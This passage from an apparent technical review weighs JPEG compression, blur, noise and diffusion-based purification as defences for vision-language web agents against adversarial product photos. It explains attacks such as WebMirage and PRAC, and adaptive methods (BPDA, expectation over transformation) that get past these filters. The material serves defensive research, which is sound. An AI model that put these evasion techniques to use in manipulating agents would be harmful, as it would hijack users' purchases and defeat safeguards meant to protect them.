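The full SHIELD system compressed each 8×8 block at a random quality (20, 40, 60 or 80) and combined the votes of four classifiers that the team had retrained on compressed images. Accuracy was 65.6% under the stronger attack, and accuracy on clean images fell by 3.5 points. A developer who rents a closed model cannot retrain it, but plain JPEG needs no retraining. The team compressed all 50,000 photographs in at most 107 seconds, about 2 milliseconds each.

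The team also argued that rounding hinders attackers who know about the compression, because it interrupts the calculation they use to work out how to adjust each pixel. Other researchers had already proposed ways to approximate the rounding, and later attacks on VLMs use those methods.

Aydemir and colleagues tested JPEG2000, which does not use 8×8 blocks and so leaves no visible block edges. At maximum compression and a perturbation budget of 5/255, accuracy was 63.4% with JPEG2000 and 47.5% with JPEG. But the JPEG2000 files were about half the size of the JPEG files, so the two formats had not discarded the same amount of information. When the team compared the formats at equal distortion, neither was consistently better.

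### How the settings compare on shop pages

The AgenticPure study tested 21 settings of JPEG, bit depth and noise on the shop pages described earlier. The table gives the results with 95% intervals. Noise settings are standard deviations on the 0–255 scale. Robust accuracy is the accuracy on 60 pages when each page has the most damaging of the eight prepared perturbations. Each perturbation changes one product photo by up to 64/255.

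| Setting | Clean cost (points) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG 95 | 1.0 (−1.0 to 3.0) | 28.3 (16.7 to 40.0) |
| JPEG 90 | 3.5 (1.0 to 6.5) | 26.7 (16.7 to 38.3) |
| JPEG 75 | 4.0 (1.5 to 7.0) | 30.0 (18.3 to 41.7) |
| JPEG 60 | 3.0 (1.0 to 5.5) | 40.0 (28.3 to 51.7) |
| JPEG 50 | 5.0 (2.0 to 8.0) | 38.3 (26.7 to 50.0) |
| JPEG 30 | 6.0 (3.0 to 9.5) | 45.0 (33.3 to 58.3) |
| JPEG 20 | 5.5 (2.0 to 9.5) | 48.3 (35.0 to 60.0) |
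| JPEG 10 | 7.5 (3.0 to 12.5) | 68.3 (56.7 to 80.0) |
| 7 bits | 1.5 (0.0 to 3.5) | 20.0 (10.0 to 30.0) |
| 6 bits | 0.5 (−1.0 to 2.5) | 26.7 (16.7 to 38.3) |
| 5 bits | 2.0 (0.5 to 4.0) | 26.7 (15.0 to 38.3) |
| 4 bits | −0.5 (−2.5 to 1.5) | 26.7 (15.0 to 38.3) |
| 3 bits | 3.0 (0.5 to 6.0) | 36.7 (25.0 to 48.3) |
| 2 bits | 10.0 (5.5 to 15.0) | 35.0 (23.3 to 46.7) |
| Noise 1 | 0.5 (−1.0 to 2.5) | 28.3 (16.7 to 40.0) |
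| Noise 2 | 1.3 (−0.3 to 3.1) | 27.1 (16.7 to 37.9) |
| Noise 4 | 1.0 (−1.5 to 3.5) | 26.7 (15.0 to 38.3) |
| Noise 8 | 2.5 (0.4 to 4.9) | 30.0 (19.2 to 40.8) |
| Noise 16 | 3.4 (0.3 to 6.8) | 39.6 (28.3 to 51.3) |
| Noise 24 | 4.0 (0.5 to 8.0) | 48.3 (35.0 to 61.7) |
| Noise 32 | 6.5 (2.5 to 11.0) | 48.3 (35.0 to 61.7) |

Without a defence, at least one perturbation made the agent choose the attacker's product on 43 of the 60 pages, so robust accuracy was at most 28.3%. The mild settings barely changed that figure. JPEG at quality 75, a common choice in other studies, gained perhaps 2 points and lost 4.

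JPEG quality 10 is the clear exception, gaining at least 40 points under attack and losing 7.5 on clean pages. If a hijacked task is no worse than a failed one, it breaks even when attackers tamper with about one page in six (7.5 / 47.5). Reducing colours to 2 bits is a poor choice, because it lost more points on clean pages than quality 10 did and protected about half as well.

Harsh compression suits a shop page with large product photos, since the agent recognises a product by its overall shape. The same setting is unsuitable for an invoice because it can erase a decimal point. A developer who controls the agent's browser could compress sellers' photos heavily and leave the page's own text alone.

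Harsh compression also helped on photographs of signs and labels, where the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255. Robust accuracy rose from about 23% with no defence to 47.9% at quality 50, 66.9% at quality 20 and 76.7% at quality 10.

### WebMirage: filtering only the product photos

Han and colleagues tested filters in October 2026 as part of WebMirage, their attack on web agents. The attacker controls one image on a page, such as a product thumbnail or a tutor's profile photo, and can change each pixel by up to 16/255. The attacker tries to make the agent click on that item instead of the one that suits the user's request.

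The team computed each perturbation on many versions of a page, with the image in different positions and beside different competitors. They also analysed the agent's software to find which words in the model's reply determine the click, and optimised the image only for those. This cut the text that the attack had to control from 88 tokens to fewer than 10 on average.

They ran 2,250 tasks with four agent set-ups and six models. Of these, 1,710 were on 13 public websites for shopping, accommodation, home services and tutoring, and 540 were in the VisualWebArena shop. On the public sites, they replaced the image only in their own browser, so no real customer saw it.

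For the filter tests, they processed every product image on the page, including the untouched ones, but not the surrounding text.

| Filter on product images | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 91.9% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 89.3% | 75.2% |
| Gaussian blur, radius 1 | 100.0% | 82.5% |
| Random noise up to 8/255 | 90.2% | 81.4% |
| Random noise up to 16/255 | 58.5% | 45.7% |

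Clean accuracy starts at 100% because the team kept only tasks that the agent had completed without an attack, which overstates the losses. This may partly explain why JPEG at quality 75 lowered accuracy by 10.7 points here and by 4.0 in AgenticPure. The models were also different, and most were older.

Blur is the most attractive option in the table because it did not reduce the agent's performance on ordinary tasks, but the attack still succeeded more than four times out of five. Preserving that performance also depends on blurring only the photos, because blurring the whole screenshot would have softened prices and button labels too.

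Strong noise appears to halve the attack's success rate, but much of the drop may come from the noise making the agent worse at its task. If the noise spoiled 41.5% of decisions, on tampered and untampered pages alike, attack success would fall from 91.9% to 53.8%. The measured rate of 45.7% is only slightly lower. Han and colleagues don't report how often the agent chose the right item under attack, a figure that would settle the question.

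### Why JPEG stops some attacks and not others

JPEG did much better in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The perturbations in this paper slant a model's answers, for example towards a positive tone about a stock chart, while the answers still fit the picture. The perturbation budget was 32/255, twice that of WebMirage. On the small model MiniGPT-4, the attack raised the share of positive answers from 18% to 44%, and JPEG reduced it to 23%. When the attack aimed for a negative tone, the share of negative answers rose from 16% to 33%, and JPEG reduced it to 10%.

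Random noise didn't help. The paper describes its effect as similar to JPEG's, but in the results table 66% of answers were positive with noise, more than with no defence, and 32% were negative. JPEG also failed when the attacker put the perturbation in a visible patch. Compression reduced the share of positive answers only from 54% to 52%.

JPEG did much worse in *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024). The team computed a single pattern, with a budget of 16/255, that disrupts a model's answers when added to almost any image. They counted an attack as successful if the answer differed enough from the original one. Two answers to the same untouched image sometimes differ that much too, so the table also shows how often that happens.

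| Model | Untouched image | Attacked image | Attacked image after JPEG at quality 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 9.4% | 96.1% | 49.3% |
| LLaVA | 22.1% | 97.5% | 63.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 3.5% | 94.1% | 71.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 42.5% | 89.9% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 20.4% | 96.4% | 88.5% |

Quality 90 is mild compression, so Kim and colleagues might have found more protection at a lower setting. But mild compression was enough against the smallest-change attack on classifiers, so the attack's design must also matter.

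The budget alone can't explain the pattern, since JPEG removed the effect of a 32/255 perturbation in one study and left most of a 16/255 perturbation's effect in others. Budget does matter within a single kind of attack, because a stronger attack can still work after a filter weakens it. On WebMirage's retail tasks without filters, the success rate was 73.2% at a budget of 8/255, 93.8% at 16/255 and 98.9% at 32/255.

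The variety of conditions the attacker planned for probably matters more. Zhang and colleagues computed each perturbation for one particular image, so it could depend on exact pixel values. Kim and colleagues computed theirs on 200,000 images, and a pattern that works on all of them can't depend on the details of any one. WebMirage's perturbations had to work on many page layouts. Both of these attacks survived a good deal of JPEG compression without being designed for it.

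Whether an attack survives compression also depends on the attacker's goal. Kim and colleagues needed only a different answer, and WebMirage needed only a few tokens that identify an item. Slanting whole answers while keeping them sensible takes finer control, which compression can more easily disrupt.

Lin and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison, because they tested all their perturbations on the same 60 pages with the same budget of 64/255. The five smooth perturbations worked on 41 pages before the simulated website processing, which included JPEG at quality 75, but on only 2 afterwards. The three hardened ones worked on 37 pages before and 31 afterwards. A website's own processing may therefore stop careless attackers before the agent's filter runs, leaving those who prepared for it.

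The same study also shows that a test against a weak attack can make a filter look more effective than it is. JPEG and blur kept the agent's accuracy between 95.0% and 96.7% against Seip and Hein's attack at 8/255, but accuracy with the same filters was between 28.3% and 31.7% against the hardened perturbations at 64/255.

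## Purification with diffusion models

JPEG compression, blur and mild noise did little against perturbations that an attacker had hardened. *Purification* adds much stronger random noise to the image, then uses a generative model to restore the picture. Ideally, this recovers the product photo or text without the attacker's changes. Purification takes far more computing time than ordinary filters, and the generative model may add something that was never in the image.

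### How purification works

A *diffusion model* is an image generator that has learned to remove noise. It creates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Purification uses only the end of this process. The software adds a moderate amount of noise to the untrusted image, and the diffusion model removes it.

If pixel values run from −1 to 1, the noisy image is

noisy image = √α × image + √(1 − α) × random noise

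Here α falls from 1 to almost 0 as the *noise level* rises from 0 to 1. On the usual schedule, an image at a noise level of 0.2 keeps 81% of its contrast. If the image is scaled back to full contrast, the noise has a standard deviation of about 92 on the 0–255 scale.

If an attacker has changed a single pixel by 8 levels, noise of this strength hides the change. The diffusion model then fills in fine detail typical of its training images. But the noise also hides the page's own fine detail. For example, a pale decimal point might be two pixels square and 30 levels darker than the paper. Averaging its four pixels only reduces the noise to 46 levels, so the diffusion model can't reliably detect the point.

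Broad changes survive better because averaging over a block of 16×16 pixels reduces the noise to about 6, which leaves a smooth perturbation of 64 clearly visible. Lin and colleagues found that purification at a level of 0.4 left a median of 62% of a smooth perturbation's energy (the sum of its squared changes) in the product photo. The agent still usually chose the right product, so purification seems to disrupt such perturbations without erasing them.

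The noise level therefore affects both how much protection purification gives and how much detail it removes. The table shows Lin and colleagues' results on shop pages at fixed noise levels, against the most damaging of the eight prepared perturbations. The second column is calculated from the usual noise schedule.

| Noise level | Equivalent noise, 0–255 scale | Clean cost (points) | Robust accuracy |
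|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 12 | 0.4 | 27.1% |
| 0.1 | 43 | 1.0 | 51.7% |
| 0.2 | 92 | 4.0 | 85.0% |
| 0.3 | 157 | 7.0 | 88.3% |
| 0.4 | 259 | 15.5 | 81.7% |

At 0.4, robust accuracy falls again, probably because the products become hard to recognise. Strong noise is usable because the diffusion model restores the picture afterwards. Without that step, noise with a standard deviation of only 32 lowered accuracy by 6.5 points and gave a robust accuracy of 48.3%.

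### How four purifiers choose the noise level

**DiffPure** is the origin of the method. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proved that clean and attacked images become statistically more alike as the noise increases. They also derived an upper limit on how far the purified image can be from the clean one, which holds with high probability:

distance ≤ size of perturbation + √(e^(2γ) − 1) × *C*₁ + γ × *C*₂

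*C*₁ and *C*₂ are constants, and γ grows with the noise level. The last two terms represent the damage done by purification itself, and they are zero when there is no noise. The limit rises with the noise level, so developers can't use it to choose the best level and have to find that by experiment.

DiffPure uses the same noise level for every image. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, raising the level from 0.075 to 0.1 increased robust accuracy from 77.4% to 81.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.0% to 89.0%. The best level also depended on the kind of attack.

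**Divide-and-Conquer** adds more noise where the attacked model's attention is highest. Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Divide and Conquer* that uniform noise either leaves the perturbation in place or damages too much of the picture. For ordinary photographs, they set the noise level to 0.4 inside the attention mask and 0.2 elsewhere. The diffusion model first denoises only the masked area, as if filling a hole in the picture, until the noise there matches the rest. It then denoises the whole image.

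**SSNI** sets the noise level separately for each image. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, use a neural network to estimate how far an image is from ordinary clean images, and add more noise to the unusual ones. On small photographs, this estimate rose steadily as the perturbation budget grew from 0 to 8/255. They also give an example of why one noise level may not suit every image. A classifier labelled a dog as a frog after purification at DiffPure's standard level, but labelled it correctly after purification at a lower level.

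**DiffCAP** adds noise to an image in small steps until the image's meaning seems to stop changing (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*). After each step, an image encoder turns the image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that summarises its content. When two consecutive embeddings are nearly the same (a cosine similarity of at least 0.96), the software stops adding noise and the diffusion model cleans the image.

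Fu and colleagues' tests on the small model LLaVA-1.5-7B already suggested that purification would have trouble with text. On clean images, DiffPure lowered accuracy from 74.5% to 67.3% on general questions and from 37.1% to 20.9% on questions about text. DiffCAP lowered accuracy less, to 70.3% and 28.3% respectively.

### Why purifiers need the full-size page

The diffusion model that Pei and colleagues used for ordinary photographs works on 256×256-pixel images, so their software resizes each picture to that size. This shrinks a 960×540 shop page by a factor of 3.75 horizontally and 2.1 vertically. A letter 10 pixels tall and 6 wide becomes less than 5 pixels tall and less than 2 wide before the software adds any noise. A 176-pixel product photo still measures about 47×83 pixels, which is often enough to recognise the product.

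This explains why the resize lowered scores most on text when Lin and colleagues tested it. Scores fell by 16.5 points on shop pages and by 35.7 points on TextVQA (95% interval 29.5 to 42.0).

Cutting each image into overlapping 256×256-pixel tiles avoided the resize. Each tile starts 224 pixels after the previous one, so neighbours share a strip 32 pixels wide. The purifier processes every tile at full size, and the software blends the shared strips gradually to avoid visible seams. A shop page needs about 15 tiles. With tiles and voting over 20 purified copies, the TextVQA score fell by 4.0 points (0.5 to 7.6).

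The exact layout of the tiles had little effect on clean accuracy. The drop in TextVQA accuracy stayed between 3.1 and 7.5 points with other spacings, with or without blending. Placing the tiles closer together, so that each started 128 pixels after the last, lowered robust accuracy on shop pages to 74.2%, compared with 85.0% to 87.5% at the wider spacings.

Tiles did not solve the problem on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The purifier lowered the model's TextVQA score by 58.8 points with resizing and still lowered it by about 26.5 points with tiles. SSNI and DiffCAP lowered the score by only 2.1 and 0.1 points, but they also gave the model much less protection on shop pages. A developer can't assume that the 4.0-point figure applies to another model.

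### One purified copy or twenty

Purification is random, so every run gives a slightly different image and sometimes a different answer. The accuracy lost on clean images therefore depends on the readout, the rule that turns several purified copies of an image into one decision.

Lin and colleagues' main purifier is a fast version of Divide-and-Conquer that runs the diffusion model 4 times instead of 200. On TextVQA, when they scored the answers to four purified copies separately and averaged the scores, purification lowered the score on clean images by 10.8 points (6.9 to 14.9). An agent that purified each image once would lose roughly this much. The loss was 4.0 points when they took the most common answer from 20 copies, and 5.9 points when they did the same on 1,000 held-out questions.

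Voting also explains part of the gap between 35.7 and 4.0, because the resized version had only eight votes. But that version still lost about 25 points more than single copies at full size, which lost 10.8.

The 200-step version lost 11.4 points when the team averaged the scores of four copies, almost the same as the 4-step version. The extra steps therefore did not measurably help on clean text, but the extra votes did. Those votes take a lot of compute, because the VLM also has to answer 20 times.

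For shop pages, Lin and colleagues averaged the model's internal scores for each of the five product numbers across four copies. Developers who have to take a vote among the model's answers instead may get different results.

### Robustness on the shop pages

The table compares the purifiers with the simple filters that Lin and colleagues matched to the four-step purifier by how much they reduce performance on clean images. The attackers did not know which defence they faced.

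| Defence | Clean cost (points) | Hardened perturbations | After website processing | Held-out pages, worst of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 68.3% | 44.0% |
| Colours cut to 3 bits | 3.0 | 40.0% | 66.7% | 39.2% |
| Noise 8 | 2.5 | 33.8% | 65.8% | 42.7% |
| Four-step purifier | 3.0 | 85.0% | 90.8% | 83.2% |
| 200-step purifier | 3.0 | 86.7% | 90.0% | 85.0% |
| SSNI | 2.5 | 56.7% | 88.3% | 57.1% |
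| DiffCAP | 1.0 | 31.7% | 60.0% | 39.2% |

The simple filters barely helped against the hardened perturbations. Robust accuracy was at most 38.3% without any defence, while the four-step purifier reached 85.0%, close to its 90.0% on clean pages. The purifier's lead of 45.0 points over the best matched filter (95% interval 30.8 to 55.8) is unlikely to be due to chance.

The result also held on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where the purifier kept 78.3% and the matched filters kept at most 28.3%. After the simulated website processing, the purifier's lead shrank to 22.5 points on the first model and 13.3 points on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Purification may therefore add less on sites that shrink and recompress every upload.

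If a hijacked task is no worse than a failed one, the four-step purifier does as much good as harm when attackers tamper with about one shop page in 21. JPEG at quality 10 reaches that point at one page in six.

Purification also worked on photographs containing text when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255. Robust accuracy was 87.6% with the four-step purifier, 84.7% with SSNI and 60.6% with DiffCAP, compared with 22.8% without a defence. It is unknown whether larger models would benefit as much.

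### Why estimating the attack did not help

Divide-and-Conquer uses the image to decide where to add more noise, and SSNI uses it to decide how much. On shop pages, neither way of adjusting the noise did better than a single fixed noise level that reduced performance on clean images by a similar amount.

When Lin and colleagues removed the attention mask from the four-step purifier, robust accuracy fell from 87.5% to 84.2% on 60 pages, a difference that could be chance. On 273 held-out pages, the difference was 1.6 points. Extending the mask to the whole page lowered clean accuracy by another 8.5 points and gave no extra protection.

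SSNI chose an average level of only 0.048 on the attacked pages. A fixed level of 0.175 matched SSNI's clean accuracy of 90.5% and raised robust accuracy from 56.7% to 75.0%. SSNI probably did worse because a smooth perturbation resembles ordinary picture content, such as a shadow or a gradual change of colour. When the team added one, SSNI's average level on the tiles that covered the altered photo rose only from 0.0785 to 0.0793.

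SSNI beat a fixed noise level of 0.048, which gave a robust accuracy of 33.3%. This may be because SSNI adds more noise to photos than to blank parts of the page, whether or not anyone has tampered with them.

DiffCAP performed no better, or only slightly better, than no defence. Lin and colleagues tried five versions of its stopping rule, and robust accuracy stayed between 28.3% and 35.0%. Their implementation closely matched the published results on ordinary photographs, so a fault in it is unlikely to explain the poor performance.

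The size of the perturbations probably matters more. Fu and colleagues tested DiffCAP at budgets of up to 16/255, a quarter of the budget used on the shop pages. With DiffCAP at 16/255, LLaVA's captions for everyday scenes scored 109.7 on a standard quality measure, compared with 115.5 for clean images and 1.5 for attacked images without a defence. An embedding may settle while a large perturbation is still strong enough to change the agent's choice.

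A fixed noise level is simpler to run than one chosen for each image, and an unusual image is less likely to cause a bad setting. But it adds as much noise to every clean image as the strongest expected attack requires.

### Invented characters

A diffusion model might replace a digit with a different, sharp one, whereas a blur makes the digit harder to read. This problem is well known in image restoration, where *Text-Aware Image Restoration with Diffusion Models* (2025) calls it "text-image hallucination", meaning plausible but incorrect patterns that look like text. *Unified Diffusion Transformer for High-fidelity Text-Aware Image Restoration* (2025) also reports it for degraded text, and gives documents as one example of where such text occurs.

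In *TGSR*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) enlarged 847 real low-quality photographs with several methods and ran text-recognition software on the results. After ordinary bicubic enlargement, 68.8% of the words the software reported were correct. With eight diffusion models, the figure ranged from 44.9% to 59.8%.

The diffusion models increased the number of correct words as well as wrong ones. The software correctly read 36% to 43% of all the words in their images, compared with 22% after bicubic enlargement. The wrong words matter more for an agent paying an invoice, because an unreadable total can prompt it to ask the user, but a sharp, false total gives it no reason to ask.

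The errors were most common in small text. In another test, Hu and colleagues deliberately degraded photographs and restored them with one diffusion model. A VLM then failed to read 76.7% of 271,226 pieces of text correctly. That figure includes illegible text, so it overstates how much text the diffusion model invented.

These rates don't carry over directly to purification, which usually starts from a sharp image. But the cause could be the same, because the diffusion model has to fill in strokes hidden by noise and may get them wrong. Lin and colleagues used a model trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of objects and animals, so its training data probably included few pages of dense text. Their TextVQA scores don't separate invented words from unreadable ones, and they didn't test invoices, tables or contracts.

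A developer can test for invented characters by purifying invoices with known totals and keeping separate counts of digits that changed into other digits and digits that became illegible. Voting across several purified copies won't remove an error if the diffusion model produces the same wrong character in each one.

Hu and colleagues reduced the errors by detecting unreliable text and making it more like a plain enlargement of the original. With one diffusion model, this raised the share of reported words that were correct from 53.2% to 70.9%. A purifier can't use the method unchanged, because the original pixels may contain the attacker's perturbation.

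### Is purification fast enough?

Seip and Hein argue that purification would add "prohibitive latency" to every step of an interactive agent, although they did not test this. Nie and colleagues, who developed DiffPure, described it as too slow for real-time tasks. But Fu and colleagues consider the newer DiffCAP practical for real-time use. In their tests it took about 1.1 seconds per image, compared with 2.3 for DiffPure.

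Lin and colleagues' timings show that the answer depends on the version and on how many copies the agent needs. The last column below assumes that one chip processes the copies one after another, and it does not include the VLM's running time.

| Purifier and task | Seconds per copy | Copies | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 steps, shop page | 45.57 | 4 | 182 |
| SSNI, shop page | 12.35 | 10 | 124 |
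| DiffCAP, shop page | 0.57 | 8 | 4.6 |
| Four steps, shop page | 1.05 | 4 | 4.2 |
| Four steps, photograph with text | 1.41 | 20 | 28 |

"Prohibitive" fairly describes the 200-step version, and arguably 20 votes on every page of text. The word seems too strong for the four-step purifier on a shop page, where a user might accept a four-second wait before a purchase.

A 1920×1080 screenshot, however, needs about 45 tiles, three times as many as the test page. If the time grows in proportion, purification would add nearly 13 seconds to each decision and over four minutes to a 20-step task. Spreading the tiles over several chips would shorten the wait but not reduce the total amount of computation.

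Purifying only the images that strangers supplied would take less computation. Each of the five product photos fits into a single tile, so a shop page would need 5 tiles instead of 15, and the prices and buttons would stay sharp. This should protect against a seller who controls only a photo, but Lin and colleagues measured only its effect on clean accuracy. The method also requires software that identifies which parts of the page came from outside.

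All these timings are for single decisions, and how a purifier affects clicking, scrolling and recovery from errors over a complete task is still unknown.

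## Attackers who know the preprocessing

The four-step purifier kept an agent's accuracy at 87.5% on tampered shop pages, but the attackers in that test didn't know about it. An adaptive attacker accounts for the preprocessing when computing the perturbation. This removes most of the benefit of JPEG compression and random noise, and part of the benefit of purification.

### How a filter becomes part of the attack

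To compute a perturbation, an attacker needs the *gradient*, which shows how a slight change to each pixel would affect the score of the answer the attacker wants. A grey-box attacker calculates the gradient of the model alone. But if the agent filters its images, its answer depends on *f*(*g*(*x*)), where *x* is the image, *g* is the filter and *f* is the model. An adaptive attacker therefore treats the filter as another layer of the model and calculates the gradient of *f*(*g*(*x*)).

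Many filters are easy for an attacker to account for. Blurring and resizing compute each new pixel as a weighted sum of old ones, so the attacker only needs to know the weights. Cropping copies pixels unchanged. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) concludes that a fixed crop and resize gives no protection once the attacker has access to it.

Rounding is harder to handle because small changes usually have no effect. In the earlier JPEG example, every coefficient between 35 and 45 became 40. If an attacker raises a coefficient from 37 to 38, the result stays the same, so the gradient is zero and the attacker can't use it to choose a direction. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced a way around this called *backward pass differentiable approximation* (BPDA). The attacker compresses the image normally, calculates the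 model's gradient at the compressed image, and applies it to the original as if compression had changed nothing. This gradient is only approximate, but it's usually good enough because a compressed image looks much like the original. After enough small steps, the coefficient passes 45 and is rounded to 50.

The attacker still has to run the real filter in every round. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation for the whole calculation, some attacks failed completely and others worked far less well.

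Random filters create a different problem, because the attacker doesn't know which version of the image the model will receive. The standard answer is to generate *k* random versions and average their gradients:

gradient = (gradient for version 1 + … + gradient for version *k*) / *k*

This method, called *expectation over transformation* (EOT), chooses changes by their average effect across the random transformations. Athalye had helped develop it a year earlier. Suppose brightening a pixel by one level raises the attacker's score by 3 if the image stays in place and lowers it by 1 if the image shifts. If both are equally likely, the average effect is +1, so the attacker brightens the pixel. If the attacker can brighten it by up to 8 levels, the average gain is 8, compared with 24 if the image never moved. Randomness therefore reduces the gain from each level of change, but the attacker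 can still make progress.

### Defences that failed the test

Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on making the gradient hard to calculate. The team broke six of those seven completely and one partly.

Xie and colleagues proposed randomly resizing and padding images as a defence. Their strongest attack left a classifier with 32.8% accuracy, and they dismissed an attack on a wider range of random versions as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce accuracy to 0.0% with a perturbation budget of about 8/255, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

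Guo and colleagues' transformations also failed. Athalye and colleagues used EOT against cropping and rescaling, BPDA against JPEG compression and colour reduction, and both techniques against two more elaborate methods. They made the classifier give the label they wanted every time.

PixelDefend, a forerunner of today's purifiers, used an image generator to make each picture more like ordinary ones. Its developers reported 46% accuracy on small photographs under attack. They considered a direct attack impractical because calculating the gradient was a long and numerically unstable process. Athalye and colleagues approximated the gradient instead and cut accuracy to 9%.

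Developers of defences for language models later made the same mistake as developers of image defences. They tested against a fixed list of old attacks, or against general-purpose attacks that took no account of the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using written text attacks adapted to each defence. Developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

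Both teams also argue that a defence isn't secure just because attacking it takes a lot of computing. Nasr and colleagues cite a defence that a cluster of graphics chips can overcome in 24 hours. This matters for purification, since an attacker has to run the diffusion model in every round. The seller of a popular product might well consider a day of computing worthwhile.

### PRAC: one product photo among five

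PRAC, an attack by Seip and Hein, is a direct test of JPEG on recent agents. A seller alters one of five product photos on a mock shop page by at most 8/255, and that photo covers 6.7% of the page. The user makes a request with no single correct answer, such as asking the agent to choose and buy the best T-shirt.

The seller can't know where the photo will appear or which products will surround it, so training the attack to produce one fixed click position would not work. PRAC targets the model's *attention* instead, the numbers that determine how much each part of the screenshot influences each word of the answer. It maximises the average of

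log (attention on the seller's photo / attention on the whole screenshot)

The calculation covers all five positions and replaces one competing product every 50 steps. Its main part takes 2,500 steps. The attack raised the photo's average share of the attention across four models from 6.4% to 21.2%.

The table shows how often the agent chose the seller's product. Blur and noise settings are standard deviations, in pixels for blur and on the 0–255 scale for noise. The attacker knew about the filter only in the "JPEG 75, attacker prepared" row.

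| Condition | Qwen3-VL | GLM-4.6V | Kimi-VL | EvoCUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 19.5% | 21.9% | 20.2% | 21.6% |
| Attack, no filter | 93.3% | 82.5% | 97.7% | 75.4% |
| JPEG 90 | 26.3% | 24.8% | 28.3% | 32.4% |
| JPEG 75 | 21.6% | 22.2% | 19.2% | 27.5% |
| JPEG 75, attacker prepared | 53.3% | 32.4% | 34.4% | 45.1% |
| Blur 0.5 | 58.1% | 55.1% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| Blur 1.0 | 25.1% | 23.6% | 22.3% | 29.8% |
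| Noise 4 | 50.7% | 31.6% | 25.1% | 48.2% |
| Noise 8 | 20.6% | 24.4% | 19.3% | 27.8% |

JPEG compression at quality 75 looks like an almost complete defence against an attacker who hasn't prepared for it. When Seip and Hein included a smooth approximation of JPEG in computing the attack, it regained 44% of the success it had lost on Qwen3-VL and 37% on EvoCUA, but only 17% on GLM-4.6V and 19% on Kimi-VL. They describe this as "a large part" of the loss, which overstates the results for GLM-4.6V and Kimi-VL. However, this was only one attempt at such an attack, and a better one might regain more.

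All the blur results come from attackers who had not prepared for blur, so the low success rates with a blur of 1.0 are weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who expects it. Seip and Hein point out that an attacker could include blur in the calculation too. This should be easier than with JPEG, because blur involves no rounding until the software stores the result.

Seip and Hein didn't measure how much these filters reduce accuracy on ordinary tasks. *MissClick* gives some figures for clicking. JPEG compression at quality 75 lowered accuracy from 84.2% to 79.3% for OS-Atlas and from 88.3% to 87.5% for UGround. A blur of 1.0 lowered it to 80.8% and 87.7%, respectively. The paper warns that its filter tests don't establish robustness against an adaptive attacker.

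PRAC also worked in other settings when no filter was applied. On a mock accommodation site with eight listings, the four models chose the attacker's listing 50.5% of the time on average, compared with 11.2% without an attack. On the shop page, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, four times the size of the main test model, still chose the seller's product 71.5% to 80.3% of the time, depending on the agent's instructions.

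### AgenticPure: attacking through the purifier

Lin and colleagues gave the attacker a much larger budget, 64/255, on their shop pages. Their adaptive attack starts from a grey-box perturbation and improves it over 60 rounds. For random defences, it averages the gradient over two random versions in each round. It calculates exact gradients through every step of the diffusion model, so only JPEG needs BPDA.

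The team computed two adaptive perturbations for each page, one unrestricted and one smooth. The last column gives robust accuracy against whichever did the most damage out of these two and the original grey-box perturbation.

| Defence | Clean cost (points) | Pages attacked | Robust accuracy, grey-box | Robust accuracy, adaptive (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG 60 | 3.0 | 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% (1.7 to 16.7) |
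| Noise 16 | 3.4 | 60 | 39.6% | 12.1% (5.0 to 20.0) |
| Purification at a fixed level of 0.2 | 4.0 | 60 | 85.0% | 50.8% (38.3 to 63.3) |
| Four-step purifier | 3.0 | 60 | 87.5% | 57.5% (45.0 to 70.0) |
| Four-step purifier, stronger setting | 5.3 | 60 | 89.2% | 80.8% (70.8 to 90.0) |
| SSNI | 2.5 | 20 | 45.0% | 30.0% (10.0 to 50.0) |
| DiffCAP | 1.0 | 20 | 25.0% | 10.0% (0.0 to 25.0) |

The adaptive attack lowered the four-step purifier's robust accuracy by 30 points and JPEG's by 31.7, but the purifier started much higher. JPEG and noise had little robust accuracy left after the attack.

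The stronger setting lost only 8.4 points. It uses more noise outside the attention mask, ending at a level of 0.3 instead of 0.2. Informed attackers may exploit the lower noise level outside the mask, which would also fit the large drop for purification at a fixed level of 0.2.

The extra noise is worth using mainly against attackers who know the defence. Compared with the normal setting, it loses another 2.3 points on clean pages and gains 23.3 points under adaptive attack. If a hijacked task is no worse than a failed one, the gain offsets the loss when these attackers tamper with about one page in 11. Against attackers who don't know the defence, the extra noise gains only 1.7 points, so they would have to tamper with more than half of all pages to make it worth using.

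Under the adaptive attack, the agent with JPEG compression had an accuracy of 8.3%, compared with at most 28.3% for the undefended agent under the grey-box attack. This difference doesn't show that JPEG made the agent more vulnerable, because the adaptive attack had more rounds and could tailor the perturbation to each page. The study didn't run an equally long attack on an undefended agent.

### Why the real figures could be lower

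The adaptive results are only upper bounds on robustness, since a stronger attack may exist. These bounds may be especially loose for purifiers, because their random noise changes in every round and makes the attacker's gradient less reliable.

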